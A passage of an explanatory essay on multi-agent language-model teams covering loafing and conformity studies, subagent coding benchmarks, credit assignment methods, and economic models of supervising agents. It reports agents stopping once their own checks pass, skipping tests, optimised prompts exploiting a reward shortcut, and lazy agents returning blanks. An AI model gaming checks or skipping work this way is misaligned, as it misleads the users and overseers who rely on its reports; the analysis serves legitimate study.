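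Better models had even smaller effective teams. Thirty debating copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, counted as 1.04 agents on MMLU-Hard. Agents that are usually right will usually agree, so a small effective team isn't necessarily a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97% of a sample of these questions correctly on its own, which leaves a team little to improve, though Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test it in teams.

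The formula is most useful for deciding whether to try a larger team. Estimates from teams of two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral and 11.9% for Llama. The average error for mixed teams was 27.4%, so a small pilot is much less reliable for them.

These agents had no tools and did not divide the work, so the results would apply more directly to five agents reviewing the same payments module than to five agents writing different modules of the clinic's program.

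The study's title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, showed that output per person falls as a group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the resemblance a structural analogy and do not claim to have found social loafing. Their experiment can identify redundancy but not reduced effort, because two agents can give the same wrong answer after working equally hard.

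### Whether larger groups reduce effort

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* claims to have found loafing. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a synthetic task in which the model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a system log. The prompt also included a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. The surrounding text came from one of three benchmarks.

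In most trials, the prompt described one, two, three or five auditors who would evaluate the model's answer and correct its errors. When there were two or more, the prompt added that they had already agreed on the wrong identifier. The auditors didn't exist, and the model was the only agent.

With background text from programming problems, GPT-5.4 was right in every trial without auditors and in 97% of trials with one. Its accuracy fell to 23% with two auditors, then rose to 30% with three and 37% with five. Gemini's accuracy also fell with two auditors and partly recovered with more, while Claude's accuracy hardly changed.

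The study replaces live agents with a description, on the grounds that other agents' messages reach a model only as text anyway. This is reasonable for a test of conformity, although real teammates might disagree or give reasons for their answers. It is less convincing for a test of loafing, which means doing less because others will do the work.

The trials with one auditor are the best test of loafing, because the prompt mentioned someone who would correct the model's errors but did not give the auditor's opinion. In these trials, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The large falls generally came when the prompt described a false consensus, which suggests conformity. If the number of auditors had been the cause, accuracy should have kept falling as more joined, but in most of the affected combinations it was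 lowest with two.

The study's "loafing rate" is the proportion of trials in which a model adopted the wrong identifier, and none of the study's six metrics measures how many tokens or steps the model used. In the study's interpretation, GPT-5.4 often reported the wrong identifier after making the effort to work out the right one.

When the background text came from conversations, a single auditor reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%, even though the prompt mentioned no consensus and the model adopted the wrong identifier in only about 7% of trials. The model may have made less effort because it expected the auditor to do the work, but confirming this would require measuring effort directly.

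Malenfant's game is better for detecting reduced effort because it records whether each agent pays for a query. Opus queries less often in larger teams, but this may reflect doubt about its teammates rather than reduced effort.

### Teams that divide the work

Agents that divide a job avoid repeating one another's work, but some steps have to wait for others. If agents can do a fraction p of the job in parallel, N agents can speed it up by a factor of at most

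1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Amdahl's law, from parallel computing, limits how much faster a team can finish a job when only part of it can be done in parallel. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the job is parallel, 1.7 times as fast if half is, and 1.2 times as fast if only 20% is. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared these limits with how teams performed on programming jobs when each agent's tasks were assigned in advance. As the law predicts, highly parallel jobs generally gained more from extra agents, though results varied between models. The experiment measured time, so it can show delays caused by dependencies but not whether larger teams produce better work.

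Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, also measured quality and cost. They compared a single programming agent with a main agent that could delegate parts of the job to subagents. The main agent typically used between seven and ten. The agents built complete programs for 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo provides a written specification, while ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program that agents can run without seeing its code. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the finished program passes.

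| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents added between 1.2 and 4.7 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. More than half of the largest gain came from a single task. At the same cost, a single agent did at least as well as the team. All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect how many tokens the newer models used, not what a customer would pay. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, so a user could learn very little from a comparison on one project.

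The two benchmarks also show how the structure of a job affects coordination. NL2Repo's tests check modules separately, and after five minutes the teams scored 47.2, compared with 16.9 for a single agent. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. The teams wrote this file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for single agents, and had no early lead. The clinic's booking system is more like ProgramBench, because its modules depend on one another.

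### Which jobs benefit from more agents

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A lead agent delegated work to others and combined the results. Teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents outperformed a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer to finish.

The benefit depended on which stages the lead delegated. When the workers only explored the existing program and planned, and the lead wrote and checked the code, the team scored as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Samway and colleagues then gave a Sol lead a fixed number of workers running Luna, a much cheaper model. With two workers planning, the team scored 3.2% higher than a single Sol agent, and with sixteen it scored 7.1% higher. When the workers wrote or tested code, adding more than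 four brought no further benefit.

Coordination and redundancy both seem to contribute to this plateau. Extra programmers rarely edited the same file, but they split the program into more files for the lead to integrate. Extra testers reported little new, but extra planners kept discovering more about the program they had to reproduce. Free riding is an unlikely explanation because each worker received only its own subtask and couldn't see the other workers' conversations, so it had little way of knowing how large the team was.

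Delegating programming, rather than planning, helped most on a second benchmark, which supplies the file layout and function outlines in advance. A user who has already specified how the clinic's five modules fit together may therefore gain little from more planners.

Some coordination failures are easy to fix. When the lead could keep working while its workers ran, it often acted on partial results or finished before they did, which lowered the team's score by about six points. Detailed instructions that included waiting for every report closed the gap. Letting agents message one another as they worked didn't improve scores, and it lowered the scores of all-Luna teams by 4.4 to 7.1 points.

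*Agensh* (2026) scales to 1,024 agents, but it uses only the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. One involves the video software FFmpeg, whose original code is far larger than that of a typical clinic's booking system. Results on such tasks would be a poor guide to how many agents an ordinary project needs.

The evidence conflicts on whether difficult tasks benefit most. Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on the harder ProgramBench tasks, while Samway and colleagues found larger gains on the easier ones. One possible reason is that Samway and colleagues set the models to medium reasoning effort, while Lyu and colleagues used a higher setting. An agent that reasons less may leave more room for improvement even on an easy task.

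### When a single agent skips its checks

Teams may do better partly because they check more. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs of a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent working on difficult tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many of the hidden tests would still have failed. On one database tool, its checks had never connected to a database.

Lyu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to explore the working program thoroughly before writing code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. Across sixteen difficult tasks, this raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. Using subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The average overstates the typical gain from the extra sentence, since the median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents.

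The amount of checking doesn't fully explain the gain either. GPT-5.6 Sol teams ran a median of 17 tests comparing their program with the original, only slightly more than the single agent's 15.3. With GPT-6.1 Sol, teams ran 56 such tests and the single agent ran 19, but the teams gained only 2.8 points. The extra sentence didn't help that model, which already worked for longer before stopping.

Lyu and colleagues found that in longer runs, a single agent also benefited from restarting with an empty context window. It made faster progress during the first hour than an agent that continued its old conversation, though the two usually ended with similar scores. Some of the benefit of subagents may therefore come from their fresh context, which a user can provide without a team.

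Skipped tests aren't enough to show that the payments agent is free riding, because it might also skip them when working by itself, with nobody to free ride on. Before changing its share of the grade, the user could have it build the same module alone. If it still skips the tests, its share of a team reward can't be the cause, and explicit instructions to test would be a better first remedy.

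## Working out each agent's contribution during training

The designer can learn how the payments agent behaves without watching it work by having it build its module alone. During training, the designer can make thousands of similar comparisons by running the same team repeatedly and changing what one agent does. Credit assignment therefore replaces monitoring with computation, so nobody has to read the agents' logs. However, it can take a lot of computation, and some methods credit the wrong agent.

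### Noise from the other agents

If every agent receives the team's whole reward, the effects of the other agents' behaviour should average out over many episodes (complete runs of the team on a task). Suppose the payments agent's tests add ten points to the grade, and the contribution of each of the other agents varies independently with a standard deviation of ten points. With one other agent, the designer needs 50 runs with the tests and 50 without to measure their value with a standard error of two points. With four other agents, the designer needs 200 of each, and with ten, 500 of each.

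A team of eleven therefore needs ten times as many episodes as a team of two. Each episode also runs 5.5 times as many agents, so training takes 55 times as much computation. I calculated these figures from the noise contributed by the other n − 1 agents; they are not measurements. They overstate the problem if the agents are copies of one policy doing similar work, because each episode then supplies eleven examples to learn from instead of two.

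Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a related result. Policy-gradient training repeatedly estimates how a small change in an agent's parameters would affect the average reward. A learner that uses the joint value of everyone's actions gets a noisier estimate than one that knows only the average value of its own action. The extra variance is at most

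(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²).

Here ε is the most that one agent's choice of action can move the expected reward away from its average, and B measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The discount factor γ is the weight that training gives each step relative to the one before. The formula gives an upper limit, so the noise can grow in proportion to n − 1 but doesn't have to.

In Ray's model, measurement noise limits team size only because the agents dislike risk. Noise in the learning signal limits team size even if the agents don't mind risk, because the designer has to pay for every episode. With money for 200 runs of each kind, the designer could measure the value of the tests with that precision in a team of five, but not in a team of eleven.

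### Difference rewards, counterfactual baselines and Shapley values

Better methods compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Suppose three of the clinic's agents review the finished program. Each reviews carefully half the time and skims the other half, and skimming finds no faults. In one run, all three review carefully. The payments and calendar agents find the same refund fault, worth six points, and the reminders agent finds a different fault, worth four. The grade rises by ten points, and the table shows each agent's credit.

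| Agent | Shared reward | Difference reward | Counterfactual baseline | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Calendar | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reminders | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result without that agent:

Dᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work published by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001. If the agents' contributions add up, the subtraction removes all the noise the other agents add. Any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward, because R₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what the agent does.

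To calculate R₋ᵢ, the designer has to run the team again without agent i. Doing this for every agent takes n extra runs of n − 1 agents each, which is 20 agent-runs for a team of five and 90 for a team of ten.

Leaving an agent out may also be the wrong comparison. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) defines the comparison by replacing the agent's action with a default action, but points out that a suitable default can be hard to choose. The clinic's program scores 80 if the payments agent tests its module, 70 if it doesn't, and perhaps zero with no payments module. If the default is no module, the agent earns 80 for a tested module and 70 for an untested one. If the default is an untested module, it earns 10 for a tested module and zero for an untested one. Testing earns ten more points either way, but with the first default, training may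 also reinforce untested modules unless it subtracts an average from the rewards.

Difference rewards are also a poor record of who contributed. The payments and calendar agents both get zero in the table, although the grade would have fallen by six points if both had skimmed. If training reduced both agents' reviewing at the same time, the team would miss the fault.

A counterfactual baseline avoids both the extra runs and the default action. Foerster and colleagues train a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's eventual reward from the situation s and everyone's actions. Agent i's credit is the predicted reward for what it did, minus the average prediction over everything it might have done:

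Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with a′ in place of aᵢ).

Here Q is the critic's prediction, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i chooses action a′. If the reminders agent skims, the grade rises by six points instead of ten. The average rise is therefore eight points, so the agent gets +2 for reviewing carefully and −2 for skimming. The gap is four points, the same as with difference rewards.

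This method scales well when each agent has few possible actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but Foerster and colleagues' critic takes the other four agents' actions as input and makes only ten predictions, one for each action the fifth agent could take. They tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft, where it significantly outperformed other methods of the same type.

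Kuba and colleagues prove that with this baseline the limit on the extra variance no longer depends on n, provided the critic is exact. The agent's own choices still add noise, especially when a rare action is very valuable. In their example, an agent takes an action worth 2 80% of the time, an action worth 1 10% of the time, and an action worth 100 the remaining 10%. Raising the baseline from the usual average, 11.7, to about 43.7 reduces the variance of the estimate from 1,015 to 673.

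An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every team S that excludes agent i, and v(S) is the result that team would achieve. The payments agent adds six points in the half of the orders where it joins before the calendar agent and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, three. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive: agents with equal roles receive equal credit, irrelevant agents receive none, and the credits add up to the team's result.

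Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the result of every possible team, which means 32 teams for five agents and more than a million for twenty. Designers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team. The calculation also takes much less computation if the team's output is a list of separate findings, because the designer can grade different combinations of the agents' lists without running the agents again. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) applies Shapley credit to teams of language models that audit collections of documents. Agents that report the same finding share the credit, and each wrong claim counts against the agent that made it. In longer tasks, the value of a contribution may not be apparent until much later. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) therefore has agents estimate their contributions and bargain over the rewards.

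Dividing the whole result fairly doesn't necessarily give agents the right incentives. Suppose a careful review takes two points' worth of effort. The payments and calendar agents each receive three points of Shapley credit, so both keep reviewing even though one of the reviews is redundant. Agents can also do too little when their work is complementary. If two modules are worth ten points together and nothing separately, each agent gets five. An agent whose module takes seven points' worth of effort would stop working, even if the other module takes only one and the team would gain two points overall. Difference rewards would give each agent ten points, which is enough to keep both working.

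*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports that a training method with Shapley-based credit beat single-agent systems by an average of 23.66% and other multi-agent systems by 14.05% on four question-answering and web-search benchmarks. The comparisons are between complete training systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the credit rule. Such evidence is still scarce, and only six of the 69 papers in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, are about multi-agent systems.

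### Replaying a run from one message

A language model's action is often an entire message, so a critic can't compare it with every alternative. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), instead returns the team to the point just before a message, samples several alternative messages, and lets the later agents finish the job several times after each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the other alternatives.

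Chen, Sun and colleagues compared C3 with a critic in a team of two, in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and the other writes it. As a reference, they ranked alternative plans using sixteen continuations of each. C3's ranking, which used only four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic's. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest accuracy this comparison could measure.

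The two agents scored 8.28 points higher as a team on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, when trained with C3 than when trained with MAGRPO, an existing method for training such teams. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than a critic-based method because it regenerates only what comes after the message.

With k alternatives and B continuations in total, the variance of a message's credit is

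σ²k² / [B(k − 1)],

where σ² is the variance of the results that follow the same message. Chen, Sun and colleagues emphasise that this formula has no term for the number of agents. In workflows with between two and ten messages, the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. But σ² itself may rise when more agents act after the message, and the designer has to pay for replays at every message.

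The computation needed for those replays grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent in a chain writes one message, and the designer tries four alternatives at each message and continues each one four times, the continuations contain 16 messages for two agents, 160 for five and 720 for ten. If the designer can run only eight continuations per problem, a chain of five agents has fewer than two for each message, so C3 has no alternatives to compare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies this growth in computation as the method's main limitation.

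A replay is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If the payments agent changed a shared database and the record didn't include the change, restoring the text wouldn't restore the database. The replay would then start from a different situation, and repeating it wouldn't correct the error.

Removing an agent has a related problem, because later agents receive a blank instead of its message. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that this shifts the credit of all the agent's alternative messages by the same amount. The messages keep their ranking, but comparisons with other agents become unreliable. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) used removal to train teams in which one agent thinks and another solves. This often improved the teams' reasoning, but the gains varied between models and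 datasets.

### Lazy agents

When agents share a reward, one of them can score well while doing nothing. Suppose a planning agent solves 75% of problems alone. If its partner's early attempts to help lower this to 70%, training will discourage the partner from helping, even if it could eventually have raised the rate to 85%. Researchers call an agent that learns to contribute almost nothing a "lazy agent".

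ReMA is a method for training two language-model agents together. One agent plans and monitors progress, and the other does the step-by-step reasoning. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that after training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or summarised what the planner had written.

To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its prediction of the next step changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and the team's score on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

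Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's learning signal by the number of turns in the run. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both reach the right answer, each turn gets a weight of ½ in the shorter run and ¼ in the longer one. Blank replies tend to shorten the conversation, so training reinforces them more strongly. When the answer is wrong, dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger, so the formula disfavours short runs, although Zhang and colleagues claim that it favours them in this case too.

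The reasoning agent wasn't free riding in Holmström's sense, because it wasn't weighing its own effort against its share of the reward. Giving it a larger share wouldn't correct the formula.

Zhang and colleagues removed the division by the number of turns and gave each step extra credit for influencing the next one. They also trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. With a seven-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 58.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained in the usual way. The influence credit seems to matter most. Removing it lowered the score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 45.3%, while restoring the division lowered it to 47.9%.

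They call their influence measure "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar steps in different runs rather than over different teams, as a Shapley value does. It also measures influence rather than usefulness, so an error by the planner scores high if the reasoning agent builds on it.

### Optimising for team success

Training can also reward the wrong behaviour in every agent at once. GEPA, the program that taught Muse a shortcut in Malenfant's game, has a language model review scored records of earlier games and rewrite the instructions. All three prompts it produced for Muse relied on the most valuable option always being unsafe, so the agents succeeded with almost no queries for hazards.

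The shortcut raised the score that GEPA was optimising. Agents that already know which option to avoid can also answer their own questions, so each earns 1.00, compared with 0.55 when they query and warn each other.

Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed the pattern. When an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, Muse's success fell from 100% to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, its success fell to zero. For Opus, GEPA produced one prompt under which it always queried and two under which it almost never did. All three prompts achieved 100% success in the standard game, so a designer who looked only at team success in that game would have had no reason to prefer the first. But only the first still achieved 100% after the pattern changed.

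With its original prompts, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time on the two changed patterns. Agents can't see the pattern before they decide whether to query, so changing it shouldn't affect how often they query. But with the original prompts, Muse's query rate rose from 51.1% in the standard game to about 86% in the two games with changed patterns, while Opus's fell from 90.0% to almost zero. Something else about these runs probably differed, so this comparison needs some caution, but the shortcut's failure is clear without it.

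### Rewarding checks that make a difference

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards a query for improving the result. For each training problem, it creates "twins" that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can solve them all. It then replays the game with and without the agent's query. The value of the query is

(team's score with the query) − (best score without it).

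The score includes the cost of the query and the reward the agent gives up to make it. An agent earns credit only if it queries in every twin. The credit equals the smallest gain across the twins, or zero if that gain is negative.

Early in training, a useful query could earn no reward because the agent that receives the resulting warning might ignore it. CREDIT therefore optimises querying, warning and using the warning in separate stages, with the rest of the game scripted, before optimising all three together.

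With CREDIT's prompts, Muse and Opus always queried, passed on the warning and succeeded under every pattern. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B succeeded in 42.2% of standard games, compared with 2.9% after GEPA, and in 52–54% of games with the other patterns. It queried in 99.0% of standard games, so its remaining failures there came mainly from communicating and using the information.

CREDIT's worst-case rule can also give no credit to a useful query. Suppose the team scores 0.55 when both agents query. If one agent answers its own question instead, the team scores 0.20 when the uninformed partner chooses wrongly and 0.775 when the partner chooses correctly. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average without the query is about 0.49, so querying is worthwhile. But in the worst case, where the partner would have chosen correctly anyway, the query's gain is 0.55 − 0.775 = −0.225,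 so it gets zero credit.

All three of Opus's final prompts had zero credit by this measure on the validation problems. They still passed because the stopping threshold didn't require any credit. Opus needed new instructions only in the first stage, where the rest of the game is scripted and CREDIT rewards the better choice between querying and answering. Its perfect record is therefore better evidence for training in stages than for the credit formula.

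Muse and Opus also kept querying when the least valuable option was always unsafe, although an agent could then simply choose the most valuable one. In Malenfant's replays, querying improved the result in 7.3% of these cases for Muse and in none for Opus. Both models still paid for a query every time, so although they had learned to check reliably, they had not learned to recognise when a check was worth paying for.

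In other games, CREDIT sometimes increased the intended behaviour but worsened the result. In a game about sharing a limited resource, OLMo-7B used the resource efficiently 1.8% of the time with its original prompts and 29.4% after CREDIT. But team success fell from 99.7% to 58.6%, and the group's total welfare also fell.

CREDIT requires the designer to know in advance which behaviour is useful, and a designer who knows that may find it simpler to demonstrate the behaviour. Malenfant trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, to imitate scripted examples of querying and warning, which raised its teams' success rate from 0.9% to 64.7%. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to query after training on the same kind of examples, but its teams succeeded only 0.7% of the time because it rarely passed the information to its partner in a usable form.

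Malenfant tested CREDIT's query-and-warning training only in teams of two, where each problem has four twins. Each agent has two unsafe options in this construction, so the number of twins doubles with every additional agent, reaching 32 for five agents and 1,024 for ten. To use the method on the clinic project, the designer could plant faults in some copies of each module, then give the payments agent credit when its tests led to a better program. Covering every combination of faulty and sound modules would take 32 versions of the program, not counting replays.

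## One supervisor: what monitoring costs and who checks the monitor

Difference rewards and CREDIT need many runs of the same team, but the clinic's user builds the booking system only once. So someone has to inspect the payments agent's work to find out whether the agent ran its tests. Inspection also takes effort, and the inspector may be tempted to skip it.

### The case for a central monitor

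In 1972, Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one member of the team specialize in monitoring. The monitor watches what the others do, sets their pay and replaces those who shirk. The others receive agreed amounts and the monitor keeps whatever is left over, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully. Economists call the person who keeps the remainder the residual claimant.

Suppose a sixth agent supervises the clinic's five. Checking takes effort equivalent to three points and gets the payments agent to run its tests, which raises the grade by ten points. If all six share the grade equally, the supervisor would gain only about 1.7 points from checking, so it doesn't check. If the other five instead receive fixed amounts and the supervisor keeps the rest, it would gain all ten points, so it does check.

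Holmström's outsider also takes what is left over, but sees only the output and so has to penalise everyone for one agent's lapse, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's monitor observes each agent's work and can penalise the one responsible.

In an AI team, the user is already the residual claimant, because the user pays the token bill and keeps the program. On this argument, the user should do the checking. But people delegate partly to avoid reading all the work, and an agent that checks for the user doesn't keep the program, so the user has to find another way to make it check.

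### How much checking is enough

A supervisor doesn't have to check everything. Suppose it audits a task with probability a, an audit detects skipped work with probability d, and an agent caught skipping loses P. If the work costs the agent κ, it does the work when

a × d × P ≥ κ.

With a cost of 2, a penalty of 20 and a detection rate of 0.8, the supervisor has to audit at least one task in eight. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of audits needed. Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime likewise implies that a few enforcers can be enough if penalties are large.

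A second checker is usually more useful on a different task. Two independent checkers who each detect 80% of skipped work would together detect 96%, so the supervisor could audit 10.4% of tasks instead of 12.5%. But each audit would take two checks, which raises the total from 12.5 to about 21 checks per hundred tasks. If the checkers were copies of one model and missed the same things, the second would add even less.

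False accusations weaken the deterrent, because an agent that might be penalized anyway has less to gain by working. If an audit wrongly accuses a diligent agent with probability f, the condition becomes a(d − f)P ≥ κ. If f is 0.1, the supervisor has to audit one task in seven.

Monitoring deters only agents that respond to the odds of being caught. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied the monitoring rate in a field experiment with human employees. Many shirked more when monitoring fell, as the condition predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond. Those who shirked more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. Language models differ from one another at least as much, judging by how Sol and Fable behaved in Malenfant's scripted game.

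If the payments agent skips its tests because the instruction has dropped out of its context window, the odds of an audit don't affect whether it skips them. The audit schedule that would deter a calculating agent from ever skipping tests catches only one such lapse in ten (0.125 × 0.8). To correct these mistakes, the supervisor has to check most of the work.

### What a penalty can mean for a learned policy

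An employer can dock a worker's pay or dismiss the worker. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a negative score during training. The designer can make this score as negative as they like at no expense, which seems to favour rare audits with huge penalties.

However, rare penalties are a poor way to teach a policy. Suppose the designer audits a quarter of the training runs and subtracts 20 for each skip it detects. Skipping then lowers the agent's score by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 8 from run to run. Auditing every run and subtracting 5 gives the same average with a standard deviation of only 2. Estimating this average with a standard error of 1 takes 64 runs and 16 audits with the large penalty, but four runs and four audits with the small one. A policy that learns only from its own scores has to receive a penalty before it can respond to it, unlike an agent that already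 understands the odds.

At run time, the penalty is a threat written in the prompt. Such threats didn't consistently improve the work in Nahum and colleagues' experiments, although a model like Sol may respond to them when the prompt tells it to maximise its payoff. The user can also stop using the agent, but that penalises only its provider.

Sending the work back is the most practical sanction, but a weak deterrent. If the payments agent only has to run the skipped tests when it is caught, the penalty equals the work it tried to avoid. Even if the supervisor audited every task, the expected penalty would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 the agent saves by skipping. Sending work back does get the missing tests done, which is more useful than deterrence if the agent skipped them by mistake.

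### What AI checkers catch and cost

A detection rate of 0.8 may be optimistic when the supervisor has to work out which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step. Newer models may well do better.

Suppose the clinic's supervisor named the right agent 53.5% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other four. Each innocent agent would take the blame for about 12% of the failures another agent caused. With these values of d and f, the supervisor would have to audit nearly one task in four. If it identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time, about six in seven of its accusations about specific steps would be wrong, which is too many to justify penalising individual actions.

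The computation needed to check a log depends on how the checker reads it. For a run of 200 steps, reading the log once means processing 200 steps of text. Finding a mistake by repeatedly choosing the half that contains it means processing just under 400. Rereading everything up to each step before judging that step means processing as many as 20,100, about a hundred times as much as a single reading, though reusing earlier computation can reduce the work.

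For a supervisor, running the program costs more than reading about it. When Lyu and colleagues told a single coding agent to explore and check more thoroughly, its costs rose by 50%. That agent was checking its own work, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a supervisor would cost. If a supervisor did the same amount of checking on one task in eight, it would add about 6% to the total cost.

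### A supervisor that makes measurement more accurate

The audit condition assumes that the supervisor is diligent. In Ray's model, however, the supervisor is an agent with its own costs, and the principal can't see how hard it works. The supervisor makes the measure of the team's total output more accurate, which reduces the workers' risk premium, but it doesn't catch individual shirkers.

The supervisor spends m units of resources on monitoring, at a cost of km, so a better supervisor has a lower k. Monitoring divides the variance of the measurement error, G(n)σ², by m. The supervisor receives a fixed amount plus β for each unit of measured output.

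Monitoring doesn't raise the supervisor's expected reward, only makes it steadier. The supervisor therefore chooses m to minimise the sum of its risk premium and its monitoring cost,

(r/2)β²G(n)σ²/m + km,

which gives m = βσ√(rG(n)/(2k)). At this point the two terms are equal. Since the principal has to cover both, it pays 2km for monitoring that costs km.

From the whole team, the principal keeps

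n[qb/c − b²/(2c)] − n(r/2)b²G(n)σ²/m − 2km.

The second term is the workers' risk premium, and the third is what the supervisor costs. More monitoring reduces the second and increases the third. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at m = (bσ/2)√(nrG(n)/k), where together they come to 2bσ√(nrkG(n)). Substituting this sum and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the workers' reward strength:

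b = q − 2cσ√(rkG(n)/n).

The principal's profit is then nb²/(2c). Equating the two expressions for m gives the supervisor's reward strength:

β = b√(n/2).

With more than two workers, β is larger than b. The supervisor's effort reduces every worker's risk premium, so the principal has more reason to motivate the supervisor than to motivate any one worker.

### When hiring the supervisor pays

The table compares the best teams with and without a supervisor, using the values from the earlier example, where q, c, r and A equal 1 and γ equals 2. It allows fractional team sizes.

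| Noise and supervisor | Agents | b | β | m | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1, no supervisor | 10 | 0.5 | – | – | 2.50 |
| σ = 0.1, k = 0.25 | 25 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| σ = 0.1, k = 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| σ = 0.2, no supervisor | 5 | 0.5 | – | – | 1.25 |
| σ = 0.2, k = 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.56 | 0.78 |

At the lower noise level, the cheaper supervisor raises the best team size from 10 to 25 and profit from 2.5 to 3.125. The more expensive one also raises the best team size, but reduces profit to 1.56.

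Ray states that a supervisor is beneficial only if the best team is larger with one than without. The example of the second supervisor shows that a larger team is necessary but not sufficient. Each agent brings the principal 0.25 without a supervisor and 0.125 with one, because paying the supervisor takes the other half. The supervisor is therefore beneficial only if the team more than doubles, to over 20 agents, which happens only if k is below 0.3125. In general, the team has to grow by a factor of more than γ/(γ − 1), which is three if γ is 1.5.

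The comparison puts the supervisor at a disadvantage because Ray's principal gives up its free measure of output when it hires one. But the clinic's user would still have the automatic checks that produced the grade. If the supervisor's work added to those checks, the user could always pay the supervisor nothing and earn the original 2.5, so having the option of a supervisor could never reduce profit.

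The user may also be able to set m directly, for example by fixing how many modules the supervisor reads and checking the log. The principal would then pay km instead of 2km, which is equivalent to halving k. With k at 0.25, the best team would grow to 50 agents and profit to 6.25. Much of the expense in Ray's model therefore comes from motivating the supervisor rather than from the monitoring itself. However, the user can confirm from a log only that the supervisor opened a file, not that it looked for faults.

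Ray's supervisor monitors only because it dislikes risk. If its risk aversion r were zero, its effort m would also be zero, however large its reward. The model therefore doesn't fit well with a supervisor trained to maximize its average score. The designer would have to reward such a supervisor for the accuracy of its reports instead of giving it a share of the team's output.

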